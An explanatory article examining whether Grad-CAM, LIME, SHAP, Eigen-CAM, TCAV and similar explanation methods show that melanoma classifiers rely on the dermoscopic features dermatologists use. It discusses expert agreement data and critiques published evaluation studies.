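# Do heatmaps and TCAV show whether skin lesion classifiers use clinically meaningful features?

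## What does a dermatologist look for, and when would an explanation reflect it?

Dermoscopy is the examination of a skin lesion through a magnifying, lit instrument that shows structures below the surface. Dermatologists use it mainly to find melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) reports that melanoma makes up less than 5% of skin cancers but is more lethal than all the others combined. Researchers have trained neural networks to diagnose melanoma from dermoscopic photographs, and they often publish an explanation along with the classifier. This is usually a heatmap, which marks the image regions that a method such as Grad-CAM rates as important to the prediction. A less common choice is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how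 sensitive a prediction is to a named feature. Researchers present both as evidence that the network uses the features a dermatologist would use. Judging that claim requires knowing which features dermatologists use and how well they agree about them.

Most lesions that resemble melanoma are harmless. A naevus, or mole, grows from the same pigment cells and can share many of melanoma's structures. A seborrhoeic keratosis is a benign, wart-like growth of other skin cells that can be dark enough to be mistaken for melanoma. Dermoscopy helps distinguish these lesions. *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians* gives its sensitivity (the share of melanomas that readers catch) as 90%, against 74% for the naked eye. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) report in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* that dermoscopy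 improves diagnosis for trained users but not for novices.

### Scoring the whole lesion, or scoring its parts

Experts tend to diagnose a lesion from its overall pattern, without a formal procedure. Dermatologists devised simplified scoring rules for non-experts, which Carrera and colleagues group by whether they are based on the lesion's organisation or the presence of particular structures.

The ABCD rule assesses a lesion's organisation and has two versions. The clinical version, used with the naked eye, covers asymmetry, border irregularity, colour heterogeneity and diameter above 6 mm, often with an E added for evolution. In the dermoscopic version, the clinician scores symmetry, border sharpness and the number of colours and different structures, and a total above 4.75 is considered suspicious. Studies of explanations sometimes mix the two. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues applied the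 clinical criteria to dermoscopic images and had to drop diameter and evolution, because most images had no scale and none had a follow-up.

The 7-point checklist belongs with structures. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives the scoring:

- 2 points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical vascular pattern (irregular blood vessels);
- 1 point each for irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation and regression structures.

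On the seven-point checklist, a score of three or more suggests melanoma. The points are based on odds ratios, which compare the odds of melanoma with and without a feature. Dermoscopedia's *The seven-point checklist & melanoma incognito* explains that criteria with a ratio above 5 got two points and the rest got one. It reports a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity (the share of benign lesions that readers correctly clear) of 75% for the three-point threshold. Carrera and colleagues found a much lower sensitivity of 70.6% and specificity of 57.5% from their readers' majority votes, on a set they describe as biased towards difficult lesions. The ABCD rule did about as well on that set, at 74.8% and 59.4%. So a classifier that used exactly these criteria would have a clinical rationale but might still be inaccurate.

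### The structures themselves

The definitions below follow *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020), which took its definitions from a consensus conference of the International Dermoscopy Society.

- A pigment network is a grid of connected pigmented lines. In a typical network the lines vary little in colour, thickness and spacing, which normally points to a naevus. In an atypical network they vary a good deal, which is a clue to melanoma (though many atypical naevi have such a network too).
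- Streaks are lines that radiate outwards, some with bulbs at their ends. Regular streaks suggest a benign lesion. Brown-black streaks scattered unevenly along the edge suggest melanoma.
- Dots are small pigmented specks, and globules are larger, round to polygonal bodies. Regular dots lie in the centre of the lesion or on the lines of the network. Regular globules resemble one another and have a symmetrical arrangement. Irregular ones of either kind suggest melanoma.
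- Regression structures are areas of fine grey-blue dots ("peppering") or of skin whiter than the normal skin around the lesion. They are a strong sign of melanoma.
- A blue-whitish veil is an irregular, structureless blue patch with a whitish haze over it, like ground glass.

All of these features are local, so a dermatologist can point to the veil, for example. Asymmetry and the number of colours are properties of the whole lesion. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues graded asymmetry by dividing the lesion into quadrants and comparing them, which can't be done from a single quadrant. Border irregularity falls between the two, since the border has a location but a reader judges its irregularity along the full contour. The same is true of the features described as "atypical" or "irregular" in the list above, because a globule is irregular only in relation to the others.

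Properties of the whole lesion provide much of the evidence for a diagnosis. In the readings that Carrera and colleagues collected, marked architectural disorder (a generally chaotic layout) had an odds ratio of 6.6 for melanoma, and a pattern with no axis of symmetry had 4.9. The ratios were lower for an atypical network (2.8), the blue-whitish veil (2.3), regression (2.0) and streaks (1.5). An explanation that only marks locations may therefore have trouble showing the strongest evidence in the image.

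### How far experts agree

Carrera and colleagues had 130 people, nearly all regular users of dermoscopy, read 477 lesions between them. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues compared five readers on 200 images (*Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, 2022). Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues collected textbook examples of 31 features from experts and had 20 expert readers mark 248 of the images, with five readers per image (*Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, 2024). The three groups used different statistics, but in each, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

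| Feature | Extent | Carrera and colleagues (intraclass correlation) | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues (Fleiss' kappa) | Liopyris and colleagues (Gwet's AC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | local | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Blue-whitish veil | local | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Streaks | local | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.22 (pseudopods only) |
| Irregular dots | local | 0.12 (brown) | – | 0.28 |
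| Irregular globules | local | 0.11 (brown) | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Regression structures | local | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Asymmetry of pattern or structure | whole lesion | 0.37 | 0.49 | – |
| Number of colours | whole lesion | 0.36 | 0.46 (three or more) | – |
| Border sharpness | whole lesion | 0.16 | – | – |

Some of the disagreement in the first column may be due to training, since readers could skip the tutorials. Two observers agreed more closely in *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, with kappas between 0.55 and 0.80.

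The high values in the last column need more care. For peppering, readers agreed 92% of the time, and from the same readings Liopyris and colleagues report a Gwet's AC of 0.91 but a Fleiss' kappa of −0.04. Both statistics have the form (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If p is the share of readings that mark the feature as present, P_e is p² + (1 − p)² for kappa and 2p(1 − p) for Gwet's AC. Setting p = 0.96 reproduces both published results, because expected chance agreement is then 92% for kappa, about the same as the observed agreement, but only 8% for Gwet's AC. The share is this high because the images were chosen as examples of the feature, so almost every reader marked it. Neither statistic is a good guide to how well experts would agree on ordinary lesions where peppering might well be absent.

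Experts agree even less on where a feature lies, and heatmaps show location. Liopyris and colleagues divided each image into about 1,000 superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and asked five readers to mark the patches that contained each feature. Readers disagreed on 81.5% of the patches that anyone marked. All five agreed on 36% of the area marked as typical network, 11% of the blue-whitish veil, 3% of the atypical network and less than 1% of the irregular dots. At least three of the five agreed on 48% of the veil and 31% of the atypical network. In 92 pairs of readings, one expert's atypical network substantially overlapped another's typical network, although an atypical network suggests melanoma and a typical one suggests a naevus.

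A heatmap could thus exactly match one expert's outline of the veil and miss much of another's. Any score for overlap with expert markings has a ceiling well below 100%, and a study with a single annotator cannot show where that ceiling is.

### From photograph to logit

A convolutional network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs (an edge at a certain angle, say, or a change from brown to blue), and the resulting grid of numbers is a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on. Late feature maps respond to more complex patterns over larger areas, but at a coarser resolution. In a common design the network then averages each late map to one number and takes a weighted sum for every class:

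z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_kc · mean(A_k)

Here A_k is the k-th late feature map, w_kc is the weight of that map for class c, and b_c is a constant. The logit z_c is the raw score for the class, which a final function converts into a probability. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the probabilities fit the diagnoses of the training images. Ordinary training doesn't use labels for veils or streaks, so a late feature map may respond to a blue-whitish veil, to any dark patch, or to a ruler at the edge of the frame if rulers appear more often with melanoma in the training set.

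### Images with and without concept labels

Many of these classifiers learn from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Its 2017 challenge, which set the three-way task of distinguishing melanoma, naevus and seborrhoeic keratosis, supplied 2,000 training images, 374 of them showing melanoma. Another widely used part of the ISIC data is HAM10000 ("human against machine with 10,000 training images"). These collections give a diagnosis for each image but mostly lack concept labels, which record the dermoscopic features an expert sees in the image. One exception is the ISIC Archive's *EASY Dermoscopy Expert Agreement Study*, which holds the 248 textbook images with every reader's markings.

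Work on concepts therefore relies on two small datasets. PH2 has 200 dermoscopic images (80 common naevi, 80 atypical naevi and 40 melanomas) with concept labels, outlines of the lesion and masks for its colours. Derm7pt has 1,011 cases. Its home page, Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, describes over 2,000 clinical and dermoscopic images with labels for the seven checklist criteria. Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018) introduced the set in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. Lucieri and colleagues count 182 lesions with a blue-whitish veil among its 823 melanomas and naevi, compared with 36 images in PH2. Derm7pt has no labels for asymmetry or the number of colours, so of the two sets, only PH2 can be used to study these whole-lesion concepts. In PH2, 52 lesions are asymmetric in both axes and 39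 show three or more colours.

*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that manual concept labels still exist for only a small fraction of digital skin images. It mentions that MILK10k, a recent collection, takes its concept labels from an image-text model instead. Such labels are easier to produce, but a test built on them inherits the labelling model's errors.

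### Three questions that published claims merge

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to an expert, so testing plausibility requires only explanations and dermatologists. For instance, Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues had two dermatologists grade asymmetry, border and colour in 100 melanomas and then grade the heatmaps for the same three criteria. The procedure would have been the same if the heatmaps had come from somewhere other than the classifier.

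An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier uses. Expert opinion can't establish faithfulness, because a heatmap that highlights a ruler in the photo looks absurd but may be accurate. To test this, researchers have to alter the image and measure how the logit changes, or build a classifier whose correct explanation they know beforehand.

A classifier either uses clinical features or doesn't, regardless of what an explanation of it shows. A faithful explanation can help establish whether it uses a particular feature only if the explanation method can express that feature. For example, a heatmap that highlights the edge of a lesion is consistent with a classifier that uses streaks, one that uses border irregularity, and one that only responds to dark skin next to pale skin.

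Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Lucieri and colleagues, for example, conclude from their TCAV scores that the network uses disease-related concepts "in the correct way". "Correct" here means that the scores match what dermatologists would expect, which makes them plausible. But "uses" is a claim about the classifier, and supporting it requires separate evidence that the scores are faithful.

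Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own photographs, and its surgeons have drawn ink marks beside most of the melanomas before removing them. The classifier learns to detect ink. A dermatologist opens an image of a melanoma with a blue-whitish veil and a small ink mark in the corner. The classifier gives melanoma a probability of 94%, and the heatmap highlights the veil because this heatmap method favours strong contrast near the centre of any image. The dermatologist finds the explanation convincing. Then a colleague digitally erases the ink, and the probability drops to 8%. When she restores the ink and paints over the veil, the probability returns to 94%. The classifier was using the ink and no clinical feature, although the heatmap had highlighted one.

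## How is a heatmap made, and what can it say about borders and colour?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) builds a heatmap from a network's late feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* as a method that works on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining. It takes a photograph and a class, such as melanoma, and has five steps.

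1. Compute the gradient of the class logit z_c with respect to every number in the late feature maps. The gradient ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j) is the rate at which the logit would rise if map k had a slightly higher value at row i, column j.
2. Average the gradients over the Z positions of each map, which gives the map a single weight: a_kc = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A_k(i,j).
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together: S_c(i,j) = Σ_k a_kc · A_k(i,j).
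4. Set negative sums to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it over the photograph as colour.

The weights are easy to interpret in the network design described earlier, where the logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the maps' averages. The gradient is then w_kc/Z at every position, so averaging it loses no information, and the sums from step 3 add up to exactly z_c − b_c. Through step 3, the grid therefore shows exactly how much each position added to the logit. Other designs, such as the older VGG networks, have more layers between the feature maps and the logit, so the gradient can differ between positions and a single weight per map is only an approximation.

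Suppose a tiny network of the simple design has two late feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. One responds to blue haze and has a weight of 0.5 for melanoma. The other responds to regular globules, which suggest a benign lesion, and has a weight of −0.25 for melanoma.

| Cell | Haze map | Globule map | Weighted sum (step 3) | Heatmap (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
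| Lower left | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the upper left cell of the heatmap is bright. The globules at the upper right counted against melanoma as strongly as the haze counted for it, but step 4 removed them from the heatmap. The lower left cell contains both haze and globules, whose effects cancel, so it looks the same as the empty cell beside it. The four weighted sums add up to zero, so together these features did not change the logit, but the heatmap shows only evidence for melanoma.

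Selvaraju and colleagues included step 4 because they wanted the regions that support a class, and in an everyday photograph a negative value probably belongs to another object, such as a dog next to the cat being classified. Their maps located objects less well without this step. In a skin lesion, though, the evidence for and against melanoma lies in the same object, and a dermatologist has to weigh the two. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, this turns the weights into −0.5 and 0.25 and produces a map with one bright cell at the upper right. Readers can therefore see the evidence against a class, but only if researchers publish this second map too.

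### How coarse the map is

A late feature map is much smaller than the photograph. ResNet, a common family of networks, halves the width five times, so a 224-pixel image ends up as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. (The VGG maps in *Grad-CAM* are 14 by 14, which makes the cells 16 pixels wide.)

The 7-by-7 grid is coarse for examining a lesion's border. A round lesion 160 pixels across, in the centre of the image, touches 25 of the grid's cells. Sixteen of them contain both lesion and surrounding skin, although four of those contain only a sliver of skin. Heat in such a cell could come from the lesion, the skin or the edge between them. It could also come from outside the cell, because each value in a late feature map depends on an area of the image larger than its cell.

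The structures inside the lesion are even finer. A line of a pigment network may be three pixels wide, so one cell can cover several lines and the gaps between them but has only one value. Researchers also shrink the photographs beforehand. For example, in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) cropped each HAM10000 image to its central 450-pixel square and reduced it to 224 pixels, which halves the width of every line.

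Step 5 then hides how coarse the grid is. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. One hot cell in a 7-by-7 grid becomes a smooth spot that fades out across 64 pixels, and a ring of hot cells becomes a band that appears to follow the lesion's outline.

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 neural networks to distinguish melanomas from naevi in HAM10000 and examined a naevus that all 30 had classified as melanoma. The lesion had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma, so the mistake may have had a clinical rationale. The Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire lesion, so it couldn't show whether the pigment networks had led to the mistake. Young and colleagues call the explanation "clinically meaningless".

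Selvaraju and colleagues concede a similar problem. Their heatmap locates the cat in their photograph, but it is too coarse to explain why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They bring out the stripes by multiplying the heatmap by a finer, pixel-level gradient image. Sonntag, Nunnari and Profitlich (2020) offer another solution in *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis*. Their system for dermatologists includes Grad-CAM and also RISE, which classifies the image repeatedly under random grids of black squares and calculates how much each pixel contributes. RISE can reach a much higher resolution, but it probably needs more than 1,000 predictions per image to be reliable.

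### Other heatmap methods

Grad-CAM++ corrects Grad-CAM's bias towards features that cover a large area. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three feature maps that respond to parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest part almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients position by position, which makes all three parts equally bright. This might help a heatmap show a small cluster of irregular dots. But Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients before combining them. In the haze-and-globule example, this removes the globule map, so the lower left cell lights up even though its evidence was evenly balanced.

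*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the regions where the map is active stay visible. The map's weight depends on the class score of this masked photograph minus that of a baseline image. Score-CAM then converts the weights into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a map that lowers the melanoma score still adds a little heat. The method is also slower, because the network has to classify one masked photograph for every feature map (512 in the last layers of VGG-16).

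Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) is the only method here that doesn't depend on the chosen class. It displays the first principal component of the late feature maps, which is the combination of maps that accounts for most of their activity. It doesn't use the logit, so melanoma and naevus get the same heatmap. In the haze-and-globule example, the upper right cell held the strongest evidence against melanoma, yet it would be the brightest, at 3.97 compared with 0.26 for the upper left, because the globule map has the largest values.

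Muhammad and Yeasin treat this independence as an advantage. When they altered images slightly so that the network misclassified them, the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same. That is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know the reason for a classification, and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction. Yet Eigen-CAM located objects in everyday photographs better than Grad-CAM did, with an error rate of 47.7% against 56.5% on VGG-16. A heatmap can therefore locate an object well without using any information about the network's decision.

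LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, grey out random sets of them and record the network's probability for the class each time. They then fit a linear formula to these probabilities, with one coefficient per superpixel, giving more weight to samples closer to the original image. The coefficient is positive if the superpixel raised the probability and negative if it lowered it.

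*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. On a 224-pixel image, each superpixel covers about 1,000 pixels, almost the same area as a 32-pixel cell. Superpixels follow the contours in the image, but LIME draws them before the network classifies any altered versions. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that LIME tends towards sharp boundaries between superpixels. If a LIME map traces a lesion's border neatly, the outline may come from how LIME divided the image and have little to do with the classifier.

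Kernel SHAP uses the same linear formula as LIME but weights the samples differently. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, choose the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the regions could be revealed. With M regions, a sample that shows s of them gets the weight (M − 1) / (C(M,s) · s · (M − s)), where C(M,s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. The coefficients then add up to the difference between the prediction for the full image and the prediction with every region hidden, which LIME does not guarantee. The calculation usually assumes that the hidden regions are independent of the visible ones, which is doubtful for neighbouring patches of the same lesion.

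Integrated gradients works on single pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it by a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph. The method adds up the gradients of the prediction F along this path. A colour value x_i with the baseline value x′_i gets the score

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

and all the scores together equal the difference between the two predictions. One consequence matters for dermoscopy. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever its role, because x_i − x′_i is zero. The darkest parts of a melanoma may then look unimportant.

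### A location is not a property

Pixel-level methods can in principle pick out a single line of a pigment network. But like Grad-CAM, they assign only a number to each position, which can indicate how much the position mattered but not which of its properties mattered.

A bright ring along a lesion's border could mean that the classifier uses the border's irregularity, but it could also mean that it uses only the contrast with the skin, the lesion's size in the frame (which depends on where the border runs and on the magnification), or something about the adjacent skin, such as redness. Smoothing the outline without changing the contrast would affect the output of a classifier that measured irregularity but not one that measured contrast. That test requires altering the image, and the heatmap doesn't show its result. Young and colleagues add that some heatmap methods behave much like edge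 detectors, in which case a bright border may not reflect the classifier at all.

It is no easier to tell from a heatmap whether a network uses colour. Margeloiu and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that contain small, deliberately misleading changes. In one melanoma, the integrated gradients map of the adversarially trained network was brightest where the colour varied most. They took this as a sign that such networks may learn robust features, and pointed out that colour variation is common in melanoma. But a region where the colour varies also contains edges, texture and dark pigment, and any of these could have made the map bright there. In other images, the maps of adversarially trained networks also highlighted hairs and dark regions.

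The way Margeloiu and colleagues drew the maps also removed some information about colour. Integrated gradients gives separate scores for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and they added up the absolute values of these scores. A pixel with +3 for red and −3 for blue therefore gets a 6, as does a pixel with +6 for green alone.

Whole-lesion properties, such as the number of colours, have no single location for a heatmap to highlight, and each patch of colour might be unremarkable on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, writing that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the predictions of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues had a related difficulty when their dermatologists tried to grade colour heterogeneity. Heatmaps have their own reds and blues, so every map would have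 counted as severely heterogeneous. The dermatologists instead compared the positions of the heat and the abnormal colours, which is a test of location.

For example, suppose a classifier responds to asymmetry. It gives melanoma a probability of 10% when the whole lesion is hidden, 20% when only the left or right half is visible, and 80% when both are. Each half looks regular on its own, but the difference between them raises the probability. The left half adds 10 points if it appears first and 60 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35 points. The right half has the same value. The two values add up to the 70-point rise, but the heatmap shows two equally warm halves, as it would if each half contained a separate sign of melanoma.

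A heatmap can seem to show colour when the network's answer already names the colour, but the heatmap itself adds only the location. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues applied their method to a network that answers questions about pictures and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant. The heatmap highlighted the red base for the answer "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". This does not apply to the answer "melanoma", which doesn't name a colour or any similar property.

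Some researchers have tried to supply the property that heatmaps leave out. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes heatmaps for one internal unit of a network at a time, so that two features at the same place can have separate maps. Somebody still has to work out what each unit responds to, for example by looking at images that activate it strongly. Sonntag and colleagues' system produces heatmaps and also calculates numerical indicators for border, diameter and asymmetry. These indicators describe the lesion, but they don't establish whether the network's diagnosis depended on those features.

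### When the heat lies off the lesion

The location of heat can sometimes be enough to suggest that a classifier is using a clinically irrelevant feature. Young and colleagues compared two networks that were equally good at ranking melanomas above naevi. One classified a melanoma correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while the other classified the same lesion as a naevus with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. No clinical feature lies there, so it doesn't matter which property of the corners the network used. Young and colleagues conclude that heat on the lesion can't yet justify a prediction, but heat in a clinically irrelevant region could be a reason to ignore one.

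Selvaraju and colleagues had some success with this approach outside medicine. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps showed only the location, a face. The researchers had to count the men and women to identify the property as gender, and retrain the network to confirm that it mattered.

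The reply is sound if the heatmap is faithful, but it does not cover shortcuts that lie on the lesion itself, such as hairs across it, or those that affect the whole photograph, such as a colour cast from one clinic's camera. Heat outside the lesion can reveal a shortcut, but heat on the lesion does not show that the classifier uses clinically meaningful features. Some study designs make heat on the lesion almost uninformative. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, for instance, used a separate network to isolate the lesion and remove most of the background before classification. A classifier trained on such images has little else to use, so the heat will almost inevitably fall on the lesion, whichever features the classifier has learned.

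## Do heatmaps fall on the features dermatologists consider important?

In published examples, heatmaps often highlight the lesion, but there is much less evidence that they highlight the structures a dermatologist would point to inside it, and few researchers have checked. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 that explained neural networks for dermoscopic images, 32 of them with methods that mark pixels or regions. Eighteen of the 42 used an explanation only to show that the classifier focused on the lesion or part of it. Nine evaluated their explanations quantitatively, which for heatmaps usually meant counting how many of the pixels marked as important lay within the lesion's outline.

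### Early inspections by eye

Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, trained a small network on 12,838 dermoscopic images to separate benign from malignant lesions. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the photograph, overlaid it in green and looked for matches with features that dermatologists scan for. In the last two convolutional layers, they found one map that was active along the bottom edge of lesions and another along the left edge. Other maps were active on darker regions of the lesion, on pale skin, or on pink skin with vessel-like structures. They also found maps for hair, reflections, gel and rulers. None of the maps precisely picked out dots, globules or blood vessels.

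Van Molle and colleagues concluded that networks focus "to some extent" on features like those dermatologists use, but some of these matches are loose. A map that is active at a lesion's left edge may respond to any change from pale to dark in that direction, since even a perfectly round, smooth naevus has a left edge. A map for dark regions doesn't show how many colours a lesion has. The overlays show where a feature map is active but, unlike Grad-CAM, don't account for how much the logit depends on it. A map could therefore respond strongly to rulers and have almost no effect on the diagnosis. Van Molle and colleagues acknowledge that their images don't establish a causal relation between the features and the output.

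Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?*, tied their maps to the output. They slid a 15-pixel square across each image, replaced its contents with values sampled to fit the neighbouring pixels, and recorded how the prediction changed. Their score for a patch is the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | original image) − log₂ odds(c | altered image)

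Here c is the diagnosis and the odds are p / (1 − p). If replacing a patch lowers the probability of melanoma from 80% to 50%, the odds fall from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the patch scores 2. A negative score means the patch counted against the diagnosis.

Li and colleagues showed two dermatologists heatmaps for two random images from each of seven diagnoses. In the marked regions of the melanomas, the dermatologists recognised a blue-white veil and dark brown areas without a pigment network. In the naevi they recognised pigment networks and globules, although the maps also marked the boundary of the lesion. For some diagnoses, the maps also marked the surrounding skin as evidence. Li and colleagues concluded that the patterns match the criteria dermatologists use.

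This is better evidence than a picture of activations, since each patch's score reflects how much it changed the prediction. But it covers only 14 images, and the classifier caught just 54% of the melanomas in its test set. Li and colleagues also tried squares of 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels and chose 15 partly because the results were interpretable, so they had selected for plausibility before they consulted anyone. The dermatologists then commented on regions that the maps had marked, and almost any patch of a melanoma contains something with a clinical name. A harder test would have been to have the dermatologists outline the important features first and then compare the outlines with the maps.

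### Grades for asymmetry, border and colour

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues selected 100 melanomas that their classifier had diagnosed correctly. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, first graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, border irregularity and colour heterogeneity. They then graded heatmaps from five methods without knowing which method had produced which map. The same grade for lesion and map counted as total agreement, a difference of one as partial agreement, and a difference of two as no agreement.

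Grad-CAM agreed at least partly with the dermatologists 93.6% of the time (40.0% total agreement and 53.6% partial). The counts for each criterion are listed below as total / partial / none. Each method has 200 gradings for asymmetry and colour, presumably one per dermatologist for each melanoma, and 190 for border, because the edge of some lesions could not be assessed.

| Method | Asymmetry | Border | Colour | All three |
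|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 105 / 83 / 12 | 62 / 110 / 18 | 69 / 123 / 8 | 236 / 316 / 38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 101 / 93 / 6 | 74 / 78 / 38 | 41 / 132 / 27 | 216 / 303 / 71 |
| LIME | 115 / 80 / 5 | 66 / 92 / 32 | 29 / 148 / 23 | 210 / 320 / 60 |
| Eigen-CAM | 52 / 96 / 52 | 62 / 104 / 24 | 75 / 121 / 4 | 189 / 321 / 80 |
| Score-CAM | 76 / 100 / 24 | 70 / 80 / 40 | 32 / 141 / 27 | 178 / 321 / 91 |

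Some of the paper's percentages conflict with these counts. Grad-CAM's total agreement on colour was 69 out of 200, or 34.5%, which is lower than Eigen-CAM's 37.5%. The paper's text reports 40% for Grad-CAM and ranks it best on colour, but 40% is its result for all three criteria together. LIME had no agreement on border in 32 out of 190, or 16.8%, but the paper reports 6.84%.

The grading rules matter more than these slips. For asymmetry, the dermatologists divided the heatmap into quadrants and compared them, as they had done with the lesion. Total agreement therefore means only that the map is about as asymmetrical as the lesion, even if the heat is nowhere near the parts that make the lesion asymmetrical. The border grades have the same problem. A lesion got a 1 if up to half of its border was irregular, and a map got a 1 if up to half of the border was hot, so a melanoma with an irregular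 left side and heat along its right side counts as total agreement.

Only the colour grade depends on where the heatmap's colours fall. The dermatologists located the most significant colour abnormalities and estimated how much of that area the map covered in warm colours. Partial agreement required 25–75% coverage in warm colours, or more than 75% in cold colours such as blue and purple, which mark regions as less important. A map that was blue over nearly all of the abnormal colour therefore still counted as partial agreement. Of Grad-CAM's 192 successes on colour, 123 were partial agreements.

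### How much agreement would chance produce?

If the lesion and the map each got a random grade of 0, 1 or 2 for asymmetry or border, all nine pairs of grades would be equally likely. Three pairs match and four differ by one, so total agreement would occur 33% of the time and total or partial agreement 78% of the time. A heatmap method whose maps always got a 1 would reach 100% total or partial agreement, even if the maps contained no information about the lesion, because no grade differs from 1 by more than one.

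Several of the results are close to these chance levels. Total agreement on border ranged from 32.6% for Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM to 38.9% for Grad-CAM++. With partial agreement included, Score-CAM reached 78.9% on border, and Eigen-CAM reached 74.0% on asymmetry, which is below the chance level. Grad-CAM had a much higher combined figure of 90.5% on border, but its total agreement was no higher than chance and the rest was partial. That pattern would arise if many of its maps had received the middle grade.

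Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LIME did have total agreement above 50% on asymmetry. This may still be chance, because some grades are more common than others among melanomas. If 80% of the lesions got a 2 for asymmetry, 15% got a 1 and 5% got a 0, and the maps got grades in the same proportions but independently of the lesions, total agreement would be 66.5%, and agreement would be at least partial 92% of the time. A fair baseline would use the actual frequency of each grade, as kappa does, but the paper doesn't compare its agreement rates with one.

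Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that LIME divides a lesion into so many areas and colour tones that its map can hardly be symmetrical. Because melanomas are often asymmetrical too, LIME may have ranked first on asymmetry without its maps truly matching the lesions' asymmetry. Similarly, they note that Eigen-CAM often placed a rectangle over the entire lesion, so it included most of the border and most of the abnormal colours, whatever they were.

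For colour, Eigen-CAM had no agreement in only 4 of 200 gradings, the fewest of any method. Eigen-CAM ignores the logit, so a heatmap can get the best score on this measure without using the diagnosis. Good scores were also easier to reach because the classifier's input images showed lesions with most of the background removed.

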